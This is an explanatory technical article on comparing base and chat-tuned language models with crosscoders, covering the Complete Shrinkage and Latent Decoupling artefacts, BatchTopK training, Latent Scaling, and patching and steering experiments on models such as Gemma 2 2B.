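# Latents that chat tuning adds for the assistant character and for questions about the model itself

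## Chat tuning and how its effects inside a model are compared

Chat tuning is the training that turns a language model built to predict text into an assistant that answers questions. It changes both what the model writes and the numbers it computes to produce that text. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. The paper identifies an internal component that responds to questions about personal experiences, emotions and preferences, most strongly when the question is about Gemma itself. The component reaches a strength of 57.1 on the prompt "When were you scared?" and 15.7 on "When are people scared?" The units are arbitrary, so only the ratio is meaningful.

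Gemma 2 2B also exists without chat tuning, and that version may have the component too. Novels, interviews and forum threads are full of questions put to one particular person, and a model has to treat "were you" differently from "are people" to predict the replies well. But hardly any of that text is addressed to a chatbot called Gemma. Chat tuning either gave an existing component a new use or added something new. An addition would bear on the selection view, which holds that tuning elicits and refines a character the model could already play. Finding out which happened requires a way to compare the two models and work out which of their parts correspond.

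### From text prediction to the Assistant

A language model is first pre-trained to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a huge collection of books, articles, code and web discussions. A model with only this training is called a base model. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) compares it to an author. In one example passage, Linda hopes that David, an ex-colleague, will recommend her for a job, but David wants the job himself and gives her a lukewarm reference. To write such a passage, a model needs some representation of what each character wants and knows. A persona is a character that a model can simulate in this way.

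A base model can already answer questions to some extent. If the prompt looks like the transcript of a conversation with a helpful assistant, the most likely continuation is a helpful reply. Marks and colleagues mention an early version of this method from 2021, in which the prompt began with fourteen sample conversations. Chat tuning makes such replies dependable. To produce the chat model, developers train the base model further on dialogues, adjusting its parameters to make helpful, accurate and thoughtful assistant turns more likely and harmful or inaccurate ones less likely.

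The dialogues have a fixed format. If a user writes "Hi" and Gemma replies "Hello", the network processes one continuous string: a start-of-text marker, a turn-opening marker, the word "user", a line break, "Hi", a turn-closing marker, a line break, another turn-opening marker, the word "model", a line break, "Hello", and another turn-closing marker. These markers are called template tokens, and they show where each turn begins and ends. A chat model has seen them in every dialogue of its tuning, but base models handle them poorly. Kissane and colleagues (2024), in *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*, found that Gemma 2's official format often breaks the base model, so they used the plain labels "User:" and "Assistant:" instead.

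The word "you" in "When were you scared?" could refer to the network, which computes a prediction for each next token, or to the Assistant, the character whose turns the network writes. Marks and colleagues insist on the distinction because it makes sense to discuss the goals and beliefs of a character in a story (David wants the job) even where it is doubtful to attribute goals to whatever produces the story. The network can also produce text without writing as the Assistant. When Claude Opus 4.6, a chat model from Anthropic, received "Please write me a poem about cats" without any chat formatting to call for the Assistant, it produced no poem. Marks and colleagues interpret the output as the network continuing the sentence as if it were a field in the metadata of a programming notebook.

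A component that responds to questions about Gemma's fears is part of the network and is probably involved in how the network generates the Assistant's reply. The component's existence does not settle whether anything is afraid.

### Activations, directions and latents

A network of this kind is a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a vector, called the activation, for every token in the text. In a model of Gemma's size, this vector is a list of a couple of thousand numbers. The comparisons described here use activations from around the middle of the stack. These come from the residual stream, a running total that each layer reads from and adds to. Minder and colleagues chose the middle layer because they expected it to have the richest representations.

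Researchers who want to know which concepts an activation contains usually look for directions. A direction is a fixed pattern of proportions across the whole list of numbers, and the further an activation extends along it, the more strongly the corresponding concept is present. The idea fits the way these networks work. Later layers read the residual stream largely through weighted sums, and a weighted sum measures how far a vector extends along one direction. It is still an assumption, and Minder and colleagues list it as one of two on which this line of work rests. (They state it a little more generally, in terms of low-dimensional subspaces, of which a single direction is the simplest case.)

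Their other assumption is superposition, the idea that a network can represent many more concepts than its activations have dimensions. A space of two thousand dimensions has room for only two thousand directions at right angles, but for vastly more that are nearly at right angles. Such directions are good enough as long as few concepts are active at once. For example, the directions for contract law and bomb threats aren't needed to represent a token in a recipe, so the small overlaps between directions seldom add up to much. The methods described below would all miss a concept that a network represented in some quite different form.

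The standard tool for finding the directions is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. It learns a dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation from a few of them:

$$\mathbf{h}(x) \approx \sum_j f_j(x)\,\mathbf{d}_j + \mathbf{b}$$

Here $\mathbf{h}(x)$ is the activation at the last token of the text $x$, and $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant vector. Each entry $j$ of the dictionary is a latent, which many papers call a "feature". It has a fixed direction $\mathbf{d}_j$ and a strength $f_j(x)$ that is zero on most tokens and positive on some. Training balances accurate reconstruction against sparsity, which means that few latents are active on any one token. After training, a researcher reads the passages on which a latent is strongest and proposes a label such as "personal questions", since nobody specifies the concepts beforehand.

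In 2024 Anthropic extended the method from a small one-layer network to Claude 3 Sonnet, a chat model then in commercial use, and extracted highly abstract latents. The latents' labels are still guesses based on correlation. A latent that activates strongly on sarcastic passages might track sarcasm or something that tends to accompany it.

Steering puts such a label to a causal test. The experimenter adds a multiple of the latent's direction to the activation while the model is running,

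$$\mathbf{h}'(x) = \mathbf{h}(x) + \alpha\,\mathbf{d}_j,$$

and looks at how the output changes as the number $\alpha$ grows. In Claude 3 Sonnet, as Marks and colleagues recount, latents for sycophancy, secrecy and sarcasm are strong on ordinary text in which people display those traits, and adding their directions makes the Assistant display them as well. That is decent evidence that the labels are about right. It also shows that at least some of what shapes the Assistant's manner is machinery the network uses for people in general.

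### One dictionary for two models

An SAE describes one model. The least compute-intensive way to compare two is to train an SAE on the base model and apply it to the chat model. This works surprisingly well, which suggests that tuning leaves most of the representation unchanged. It also shows which existing latents the chat model uses in new contexts. But this SAE has no latent for a concept that the base model lacks. Another option is to train a separate SAE on each model and match their latents, but SAE training is partly random, so two runs may not divide up the concepts in the same way.

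In *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues introduced the method that most of the later work builds on. They published it in October 2024 as a preliminary note from Anthropic and asked readers to treat it like results shown at a lab meeting. In programming, "diffing" means listing the lines that changed between two versions of a file. Software reviewers check only the changes, and the hope is that people who check models for safety could do the same.

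A crosscoder is a single dictionary for both models. The same text goes through the base model and the chat model, and the crosscoder takes the activation at the same layer of each. From the pair it computes one strength per latent:

$$f_j(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\mathbf{w}_j^{\text{base}}\cdot\mathbf{h}^{\text{base}}(x) + \mathbf{w}_j^{\text{chat}}\cdot\mathbf{h}^{\text{chat}}(x) + c_j\right)$$

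The vectors $\mathbf{w}_j$ and the number $c_j$ are learned, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The crosscoder then rebuilds the two activations separately, in notation adapted from Minder and colleagues:

$$\tilde{\mathbf{h}}^{\text{base}}(x) = \mathbf{b}^{\text{base}} + \sum_j \mathbf{d}_j^{\text{base}}\,f_j(x)$$

$$\tilde{\mathbf{h}}^{\text{chat}}(x) = \mathbf{b}^{\text{chat}} + \sum_j \mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}}\,f_j(x)$$

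The strength $f_j(x)$ is the same in both lines, but the directions may differ in angle, length or both. If a concept helps to rebuild the chat model's activations but not the base model's, training shrinks $\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{base}}$ towards zero. The latent from the opening example behaves like this. On "When were you scared?" the crosscoder computes a strength of 57.1 from both models' activations together, then multiplies it by a substantial vector for the chat reconstruction and by a vector of almost zero length for the base reconstruction. Because the strength is shared, a base direction of zero length means that the latent adds nothing to the base reconstruction, not that it is "off" while the base model runs.

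The sparsity penalty encourages this division of labour. The original crosscoder minimises the following loss, averaged over the training text:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m}\lVert \mathbf{h}^{m}-\tilde{\mathbf{h}}^{m}\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_j f_j\left(\lVert\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{base}}\rVert+\lVert\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert\right)$$

The index $m$ runs over the two models, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily sparsity is weighted against accuracy. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, point out that adding the two lengths separately produces latents exclusive to one model. Suppose a latent has a chat direction of length 1. Adding a base direction of length 0.1 would raise the sum of the lengths from 1 to 1.1. If the penalty used the length of the two directions joined into one long vector, the rise would be from 1 to about 1.005, a twentieth as much, and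 small useless base directions would remain. The summed version removes them, but it can also remove base directions that were of some use, so that a latent looks exclusive to the chat model when it is not. The next section covers this fault.

### The relative norm difference

To sort the latents, researchers compare the lengths (norms) of their two directions. The relative norm difference expresses the comparison as a number between 0 and 1:

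$$\Delta_{\text{norm}}(j) = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\lVert\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert - \lVert\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{base}}\rVert}{\max\left(\lVert\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert,\ \lVert\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{base}}\rVert\right)}\right)$$

Minder and colleagues call a latent base-only if the value is between 0 and 0.1, shared if it is between 0.4 and 0.6, and chat-only if it is between 0.9 and 1. Suppose a latent's direction has length 0.80 in the chat model and 0.04 in the base model. The difference is 0.76, and dividing it by the longer length gives 0.95. Adding 1 and halving gives 0.975, so the latent is chat-only. If the base length were 0.40, the value would be 0.75 and the latent would belong to none of the three classes.

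When the chat direction is the longer one, the formula reduces to 1 minus half the ratio of the base length to the chat length. A cutoff of 0.9 therefore includes every latent whose base direction is at most a fifth as long as its chat direction, so a "chat-only" latent may still have a short base direction. Gemma's chat model has larger activations than its base model, which puts the shared latents slightly above 0.5, so a value just above 0.5 isn't evidence that chat tuning added the latent.

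The measure also ignores angle, so two directions of equal length score exactly 0.5 even if they point opposite ways. Lindsey and colleagues therefore checked the angles of the shared latents separately. For almost all of them, the two models' directions were closely aligned, which is consistent with both models using the latent for the same concept. For a few thousand, the alignment was very low or negative. The researchers did not investigate these in depth, but suspected that the chat model was using an old concept in a new way.

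### What the first comparisons found

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with one million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and of its base model. The relative norms fell into three obvious clusters, one for each model and a far larger one for latents the models share. Each model had between four and five thousand exclusive latents, about half a percent of the dictionary.

Kissane and colleagues highlighted a few latents exclusive to the tuned model, which they acknowledged were cherry-picked. They could not immediately interpret most of the latents exclusive to either model. They often did find interpretable ones when they started from a token of interest and looked at which latents were active on it. The base model's exclusive latents included some for conversations between a human and an assistant of a kind that Claude's training discourages. One that they quote was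 active on dialogues with a smartphone assistant. So the base model already had representations of assistants, and tuning seems to have displaced or rewritten some of them.

Kissane and colleagues repeated the comparison on Gemma 2 2B with a much smaller crosscoder of 16,384 latents, trained half on general text and half on chat logs. They found the same clusters, with about 225 latents specific to the chat model and about 60 specific to the base model. One of the chat-specific latents seemed to respond at the end of an instruction, often just before the assistant's reply begins. They examined only a handful of latents and chose the interesting ones, so the evidence for the clusters is stronger than the evidence for what the latents mean.

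Exclusive latents are harder to interpret than shared ones. In models resembling a smaller Claude 3 Sonnet, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that exclusive latents are active roughly ten times as often as shared ones, and that many respond to seemingly unrelated contexts. They attribute this to competition for space in the dictionary. Suppose a latent reduces the reconstruction error by $B$ in each model that uses it and adds a sparsity penalty of $C$ in each. A shared latent then brings a net gain of $2(B-C)$ and an exclusive one only $B-C$. When the dictionary has too few entries for every concept, most entries go to shared concepts, and an exclusive latent is kept only if it covers several concepts at once.

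They tested this on artificial data whose true concepts they had set themselves. With 450 true concepts and 4,096 entries available, exclusive and shared latents were active about equally often. With 700 true concepts and 1,024 entries, the exclusive ones became denser, as in the real models. To fix this, they tried reserving about 10,000 of some 250,000 entries for shared concepts, with a tenth to a fifth of the usual sparsity penalty on those entries. Most of the exclusive latents were then readable, and they related to chatbot behaviour and tool use. The unreadable latents in the first experiment are therefore at least partly a product of the method, so they are weak evidence that chat tuning creates anything obscure.

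The format of the dialogues also affects the comparison. In Minder and colleagues' crosscoder for Gemma, 40% of the chat-only latents are active mainly on template tokens. The chat model may do much of its computation at the borders between turns, but almost anything it computes there is likely to look new, because the base model can do little with those tokens.

Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic developed the other early approach in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*. They start from an SAE for the untuned model, continue training it on the tuned model and the tuning data, and look for the latents whose directions rotate the most.

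In the Anthropic models, the two sets of exclusive latents are almost equal in number, and the readable ones respond to similar contexts, especially chatbot dialogue. This is odd, because if tuning simply added concepts, the base model would have no reason to have a matching set, and it bears directly on the question about "When were you scared?" Mishra-Sharma and colleagues suggest that both models may have the same concept but activate it in somewhat different places. For instance, a base model might represent an assistant's refusal once the refusal is under way, while the chat model represents it as soon as it reads the request. A crosscoder has only one strength per latent, so it cannot easily describe a concept that is active at different moments in the two models. In their artificial data, concepts that were rarely active in both models at once did come out as two exclusive latents,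 one for each model. The counts were not nearly equal for Gemma (225 against 60), and they think the near-equality may be partly due to their own models or training data. Still, a chat-only latent could be a concept the base model already had that the chat model activates in different places, and the relative norm difference cannot distinguish this from a concept the base model never had.

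## How a latent is shown to belong to the chat model alone

If a crosscoder latent has a base direction of zero length, it adds nothing when the crosscoder rebuilds the base model's activations. The base model may still have the concept, because training trades accuracy against a penalty and can result in a zero-length direction anyway. Minder and colleagues describe two ways this can happen, Complete Shrinkage and Latent Decoupling. Both come from the original crosscoder's sparsity penalty, a sum of sizes known as an L1 norm, which is why the original design is called the L1 crosscoder.

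### Complete Shrinkage

Suppose a concept adds a vector of length $c$ to a model's activation whenever it is present, and the crosscoder rebuilds a vector of length $u$ pointing the same way. Here $u$ is the latent's strength times the length of its direction in that model. For each model, the loss then contains the term

$$(c-u)^2 + \lambda u.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $u = c - \lambda/2$. If $c$ is smaller than $\lambda/2$, the best choice is $u = 0$. The penalty therefore takes the same amount off every contribution.

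Suppose $\lambda$ is 2, so the fixed amount is 1, and the concept contributes 4 in the chat model and 1 in the base model. The crosscoder rebuilds 3 in the chat model and 0 in the base model. Since the latent has the same strength for both models, its base direction must have zero length. The relative norm difference is then exactly 1, the score of a perfect chat-only latent, even though the base model has the concept at a quarter of the chat model's level.

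The lost contribution ends up in the reconstruction error, the difference between the base model's real activation and the rebuilt one, so researchers can look for it there. People who train ordinary SAEs already knew a milder form of this effect, in which the penalty makes every latent somewhat too weak. The effect is more serious in a crosscoder because the comparison between models depends on the lengths of the decoder vectors. Since Gemma's chat model has larger activations, a concept that both models use is more likely to fall below the threshold in the base model.

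### Latent Decoupling

The other fault can occur when a concept is equally strong in both models. Minder and colleagues consider a concept that has the same direction in both models but that the two activate on different, overlapping sets of tokens. For example, the chat model might activate it on 100 tokens and the base model on 60, with 40 tokens in common, where every activation has strength 1 and the direction has length 1.

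A reader of the dictionary would want three latents for this concept:

- a shared latent, active on the 40 common tokens, with the concept's direction in both models
- a chat-only latent, active on the 60 tokens where only the chat model has the concept
- a base-only latent, active on the 20 tokens where only the base model has it

But two latents can produce the same reconstruction. A chat-only latent can cover all 100 of the chat model's tokens, and a base-only latent can cover all 60 of the base model's. On the common tokens, both latents are active, and each reconstructs its own model's activations.

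Both solutions reproduce the activations perfectly and have the same L1 penalty. With three latents, the shared one adds 2 to the penalty on each of its 40 tokens because it has a direction in each model, and the other two add 60 and 20, for a total of 160. With two latents, the penalty is 100 plus 60, which is also 160. L1 training therefore doesn't favor the three-latent solution, and the two-latent one frees a place in the dictionary. The two-latent solution also produces a chat-only latent that is misleading on 40 of its 100 tokens, where the base model uses the concept too. Even when the two models use a concept on exactly the same tokens, the penalty is the same for a single shared latent as for a pair of twin latents, each exclusive to one model.

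Minder and colleagues found 109 such twins in their L1 crosscoder for Gemma. Each was a pair of a chat-only and a base-only latent whose directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9, where 1 means that they point the same way. About 60% of the pairs were active mainly in different contexts, while others overlapped considerably. These pairs suggest that the mechanism Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reproduced in artificial data also operates in real models, but they involve only about 3% of the chat-only latents. Where other chat-only latents are decoupled, the base model's version must be spread over several latents or match less closely.

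### Counting active latents instead of adding up strengths

Minder and colleagues' remedy is to limit how many latents may be active, without charging for how strong they are. The method, BatchTopK, was already in use for SAEs. During training, the crosscoder processes a batch of $n$ texts and gives every latent a score on every text:

$$v_j(x) = f_j(x)\left(\lVert\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{base}}\rVert + \lVert\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert\right)$$

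It keeps the $nk$ highest scores in the whole batch and sets the other strengths to zero. On average $k$ latents are active per text, but a complicated text can have more and a simple one fewer. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the comparison within the batch, so the result for one text no longer depends on the other texts.

This removes the cause of Complete Shrinkage, because the loss no longer penalizes the length of a direction. In the example above, the crosscoder can reconstruct the contributions of 4 and 1 exactly. The relative norm difference is then 0.875, just below the 0.9 required for a chat-only latent.

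It also breaks the tie in the Latent Decoupling example. The three-latent solution needs 40 + 60 + 20 = 120 activations, and the two-latent solution needs 100 + 60 = 160. Under a fixed budget, the 40 activations saved can be used to reduce error elsewhere. But the three-latent solution takes up one more dictionary entry, so the result isn't guaranteed when the dictionary is crowded. Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025), in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, expect other methods that directly limit the number of active latents to work about as well.

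BatchTopK is also biased, towards shared latents. A shared latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model has a total benefit of 1.2, so it is selected ahead of a chat-only latent that reduces the error by 1.0 in one model. Minder and colleagues tried a version with a separate budget of active latents for each model. It produced more chat-only latents, but also more decoupling, and the number that passed their tests did not increase. The bias seems to protect against false discoveries but also to make the method miss some real chat-only latents.

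Whichever sparsity method is used, the chat-only latent has the same direction as the shared one even in the three-latent solution, so the concept may have existed before chat tuning.

### Latent Scaling

To test a latent without relying on the length of its base direction, Minder and colleagues go back to the base model's real activations. They take the latent's strengths and its chat direction, and find the multiple $\beta$ of this pattern that fits the base activations best:

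$$\beta_j^{\text{base}} = \underset{\beta}{\operatorname{argmin}} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert \mathbf{h}^{\text{base}}(x_i) - \beta f_j(x_i)\,\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert^2$$

This is an ordinary least-squares problem with a single unknown. Multiplying out the square gives a constant plus

$$\beta^2\,\lVert\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert^2\sum_i f_j(x_i)^2 \;-\; 2\beta\sum_i f_j(x_i)\,\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}}\cdot\mathbf{h}^{\text{base}}(x_i).$$

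The minimum is where the derivative with respect to $\beta$ is zero:

$$\beta_j^{\text{base}} = \frac{\sum_i f_j(x_i)\,\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}}\cdot\mathbf{h}^{\text{base}}(x_i)}{\lVert\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert^2\,\sum_i f_j(x_i)^2}$$

The numerator measures how far the base activations extend along the latent's direction, weighted by the latent's strength. Tokens where the latent is inactive drop out of both sums, so Latent Scaling tests for the concept only where the latent fires. The base model could use the same direction constantly on other text without raising $\beta$.

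A simplified case shows what the number means. Suppose the latent's strength is always 0 or 1, its direction has length 1, and a model's activation contains the concept either at a magnitude $\alpha$ or not at all. Then

$$\beta = \alpha \cdot P(\text{concept present} \mid \text{latent active}).$$

Take a latent that fires on 100 tokens. The chat model has the concept on all 100, so its $\beta$ is $\alpha$. The base model has it on 40 of them, so its $\beta$ is $0.4\alpha$. The ratio of the two is

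$$\nu_j = \frac{\beta_j^{\text{base}}}{\beta_j^{\text{chat}}} = \frac{0.4\,\alpha}{\alpha} = 0.4.$$

A ratio near 0 indicates a latent that belongs to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 indicates one that both models have equally. Minder and colleagues use a ratio because $\beta$ may be above zero even for a concept that the base model lacks, since directions in a crowded space overlap a little. The ratio mixes frequency and intensity, so a value of 0.4 could mean that the base model has the concept on 40 of 100 tokens at the chat model's full magnitude, or on all 100 tokens at 40% of that magnitude.

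To find out which fault has occurred, they split each activation into the part that the crosscoder rebuilds and the part that it leaves as error, and repeat the fit on each. This gives a reconstruction ratio and an error ratio:

$$\nu_j^{r} = \frac{\beta_j^{r,\text{base}}}{\beta_j^{r,\text{chat}}} \qquad\qquad \nu_j^{\varepsilon} = \frac{\beta_j^{\varepsilon,\text{base}}}{\beta_j^{\varepsilon,\text{chat}}}$$

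A high reconstruction ratio points to Latent Decoupling, because other latents reconstruct the concept for the base model. A high error ratio points to Complete Shrinkage. The error is measured after removing the latent's own contribution from the reconstruction, so if the latent matters to a model, its contribution remains in that model's error.

A chat-only latent counts as chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5. The latent in the Complete Shrinkage example fails because removing it adds 4 to the chat error and 1 to the base error, which gives an error ratio of 0.25. But the misleading latent in the Latent Decoupling example passes. Its reconstruction ratio is 0.4, and its error ratio is close to 0 because its twin leaves none of the concept in the base error. So a latent may be called chat-specific even though the base model has the concept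 on two out of every five tokens where the latent fires. This matters for the personal questions latent, which has a reconstruction ratio of 0.43.

Minder and colleagues found that the ratios closely follow how much the fitted latent improves the reconstruction of each model. The exact cutoffs are still a matter of judgement.

### How many chat-only latents survive

For the main comparison, Minder and colleagues trained an L1 crosscoder and a BatchTopK crosscoder on activations from layer 13 of 26 in the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. Each dictionary had 73,728 latents, 32 times the length of an activation, with about 100 active per token. They trained on 100 million tokens of web text and 100 million from chat logs, and computed the ratios on 50 million of those tokens.

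The L1 crosscoder had 3,176 chat-only latents, of which 67.1% were false. The BatchTopK crosscoder had 134, of which one (0.7%) was false. The comparison was repeated on two Llama chat models and on two models with more specialised further training, a medical model that starts from Gemma's chat version and a reasoning model that starts from a 1.5-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1. In the table, "exclusive" means a relative norm difference of at least 0.9, and the last four columns count the latents whose error and reconstruction ratios are both below the threshold.

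| Tuned model | Crosscoder | Exclusive latents | False | Below 0.2 | Below 0.4 | Below 0.6 | Below 0.8 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | L1 | 3,176 | 2,132 (67.1%) | 13 | 201 | 982 | 2,970 |
| | BatchTopK | 134 | 1 (0.7%) | 301 | 979 | 2,035 | 3,269 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | L1 | 2,442 | 1,210 (49.5%) | 234 | 765 | 1,594 | 2,440 |
| | BatchTopK | 97 | 13 (13.4%) | 382 | 1,263 | 2,073 | 2,848 |
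| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | L1 | 1,844 | 1,071 (58.1%) | 24 | 236 | 790 | 1,330 |
| | BatchTopK | 17 | 2 (11.8%) | 137 | 517 | 1,109 | 1,990 |
| Gemma 2 2B, medical | L1 | 246 | 235 (95.5%) | 7 | 21 | 35 | 204 |
| | BatchTopK | 0 | 0 | 13 | 55 | 158 | 529 |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | L1 | 59 | 58 (98.3%) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 24 |
| | BatchTopK | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 22 | 127 |

"False" here means a ratio above 0.6, which is more forgiving than the cutoffs of 0.2 and 0.5. For Gemma's L1 crosscoder, at most 982 of the 3,176 latents could pass the stricter test.

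The number of latents that chat tuning adds depends heavily on the criterion researchers use. In Gemma's BatchTopK dictionary, 134 latents (0.2%) qualify by the lengths of their directions, 301 by having both ratios below 0.2, and 2,035 (2.8%) by having both below 0.6. These counts show no gap that would suggest a natural boundary, so a figure such as 134 depends on the dictionary and the cutoff as much as on Gemma.

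The three clean clusters in the first crosscoder comparisons now look much less informative. Switching from L1 to BatchTopK cut the number of base-only latents for Gemma from 1,437 to 5, on the same models and text. Minder and colleagues conclude that the clusters are an artefact of the L1 loss. They also examined the smaller L1 crosscoder that Kissane and colleagues trained for *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*. By their cutoffs, it had 265 chat-only latents. Of these, 17.7% had ratios within the range that covers the central 95% of shared latents, and the error ratios were even higher than in Minder and colleagues' own L1 crosscoder. A subset remained clearly distinct from the shared latents.

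In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the relative norm difference is a useful guide to which latents belong to the chat model alone. It correlates negatively with both the reconstruction ratio (−0.73) and the error ratio (−0.87). In the L1 crosscoder, however, it ranks latents very differently from Latent Scaling.

The false latents are also the hardest to interpret. Minder and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B write an explanation of each latent from sample texts, then measured how well the explanation separated new texts that activate the latent from similar texts that do not. In the L1 crosscoder, explanations worked much worse for the latents most affected by the two faults. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, they worked about equally well across the 3,176 latents with the highest relative norm difference. Latents with high error ratios in the L1 crosscoder also tend to be active more often. Shrinkage may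 therefore have produced some of the dense, uninterpretable latents that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues attributed to competition for space.

The zeros for the medical and reasoning models could mean that training on medical text adds no new directions, whereas turning a base model into an assistant adds some. But the method could also be missing small changes, so the zeros can't show that nothing was added. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) tested several methods on ten models that had each received a narrow kind of fine-tuning, such as training on documents with a false claim about baking. A BatchTopK crosscoder with 400 active latents gave usable latents for four of the ten. They explain that the few latents active at once go to frequent concepts that both models share, because rare changes contribute little to the reconstruction error.

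### The effect of the latents as a group

Latent Scaling shows where a pattern is present, but the chat model might not use the pattern for anything. To test the effect on its output, Minder and colleagues built a hybrid. They ran a text through the base model as far as layer 13, added the contributions of a chosen set $S$ of latents, and passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model:

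$$\mathbf{h}_S(x) = \sum_{j\in S} f_j(x)\,\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}} + \mathbf{h}^{\text{base}}(x)$$

They then used the KL divergence to compare the hybrid's next-token predictions with those of the real chat model. The KL divergence is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. If adding a set of latents reduces the divergence a lot, those latents carry information that the later layers use. The test covered 512 conversations in which the chat model wrote the replies.

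To test all the latents together, the researchers replaced the base model's reconstruction with the chat model's and kept the base model's error. Compared with the hybrid with no latents added, this reduced the divergence by 59% over full replies and by 78% over the first nine tokens scored. The researchers left out the first token of each reply because of a later test. The L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders did almost equally well, so they capture about the same amount of the difference between the models, though they divide it up differently.

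The beginning of a reply matters because the two models differ most there. Their divergence over the first nine tokens is more than three times the average over the whole reply. This fits the way a chat model's first few words commit it to answering, refusing or asking a question.

The researchers took the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest relative norm difference and split them into halves. Over the first nine tokens, the more chat-specific half reduced the divergence by 50% and the other half by 6%. This is good evidence that the ranking picks out latents that matter for behaviour. The same ranking failed in the L1 crosscoder, where the half with the higher relative norm differences did no better than the other half, or even did worse. When they ranked the L1 latents by Latent Scaling instead, the higher-ranked half came close to the BatchTopK result over the first nine tokens.

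Each half contains 1,588 latents, though, so the 50% can't be credited to the 134 chat-only latents alone. When Dumas and colleagues select crosscoder latents by a strict (0.3) or lenient (0.6) Latent Scaling cutoff, those latents recover only about 10% to 20% of the divergence. The strengths $f_j(x)$ also depend partly on the chat model's activations, so the hybrid receives information that the base model alone doesn't supply.

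The dictionary also misses much of what chat tuning changes, so any list of its interpretable latents is a partial account. Minder and colleagues ran the reverse test, keeping the base model's reconstruction and adding only the chat model's reconstruction error. Over full replies, this worked slightly better than adding the chat reconstruction, but over the first nine tokens it did less than half as well. This suggests that the crosscoder captures much of what sets up a reply, but that over a full reply its error contains at least as much of the difference between the models as its reconstruction does.

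Some of the remaining information sits on the template tokens, where 40% of the chat-only latents are mainly active. Minder and colleagues tested these positions directly by using the chat model's activation there and the base model's activation everywhere else. The divergence came to 0.239 over full replies and 0.507 over the first nine tokens, as good as or slightly better than with the more chat-specific half of the latents. (The chat activation at the last template token determines the first word of the reply almost completely, which is why they excluded that word from every comparison.)

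A handful of positions can therefore produce about as much improvement as more than 1,500 latents. This may be because the chat model stores its assessment of a request at the end of the user's turn and reads it from there while replying. But some of the improvement could come from correcting activations that the base model got wrong because these tokens were unfamiliar to it, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

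### Steering single latents

The patching results concern large groups of latents. To show what a single latent does, researchers have to change it alone. Minder and colleagues report two such experiments, both on latents connected with refusal.

The researchers used the harmless prompt "How do I make cheese?" and added one latent's chat direction to the activations on the user's message and the template tokens, but not on the reply. They scaled the direction by the latent's highest observed strength times a factor $\alpha$. For a latent that normally responds to requests for harmful instructions, a factor of 1 was enough to make the model say that it could not provide instructions for making cheese at home and mention the need for specific knowledge and safety precautions. A latent that normally responds to prejudice and stereotypes worked best with a factor of 5, which made the model warn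 about harmful stereotypes before discussing cheese.

In both cases the model went on to explain how to make cheese, so the two latents influence how a reply begins and which reasons it gives, but they don't control the whole reply. The different reasons suggest that each latent has a specific effect, because a general disturbance would be unlikely to produce a safety warning in one case and a lecture on stereotypes in the other. The evidence for the stereotype latent is weaker, because a factor of 5 pushes the activation far beyond anything the researchers saw on real text and so may have effects that the latent never has in normal use.

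Minder and colleagues report no steering results for the latents that respond to personal questions or to false statements by the user. The evidence about these latents comes from the texts that activate them, their ratios, and the combined effect of the larger group they belong to. One of them could still merely accompany a computation that takes place elsewhere.

Nobody appears to have filled this gap since. Dumas and colleagues show the personal-question and false-statement latents next to the same two replies about cheese. The nearest later result is in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026), which compared OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B with a model from DeepSeek and found a latent that makes GPT-OSS say it is ChatGPT when strengthened. So a latent exclusive to one model can affect how that model describes itself. But both models are assistants,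 so the result can't show what chat tuning added to either. Kassem and colleagues steered many latents from their narrow fine-tunes, including one for refusal, but none for questions about the model's own experiences.

### Dictionaries of differences

A crosscoder has to describe everything in both models, although only the differences are of interest. Dumas and colleagues tried training an SAE directly on the difference between the two activations:

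$$\mathbf{h}^{\text{chat}}(x) - \mathbf{h}^{\text{base}}(x) \approx \sum_j f_j(x)\,\mathbf{d}_j + \mathbf{b}$$

If the two models have a concept at exactly the same strength on some token, it cancels out and takes up no room in the dictionary. In the patching test over full replies, the difference dictionary recovered 88% of the divergence and its error 30%. The crosscoder's reconstruction and its error each recovered 60%. (The percentages can add up to more than 100 because the later layers don't respond in proportion to what is added.)

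The advantage was larger for chat-specific latents. When Dumas and colleagues used only latents that passed a Latent Scaling cutoff of 0.3 or 0.6, the difference dictionary recovered over 40% to 60% of the divergence. It also had many more latents that passed those cutoffs, which could have explained the result. They therefore trained a version with only 2,304 latents in total, which still recovered 37% with the 0.3 cutoff, 55% with the 0.6 cutoff and 82% with all its latents.

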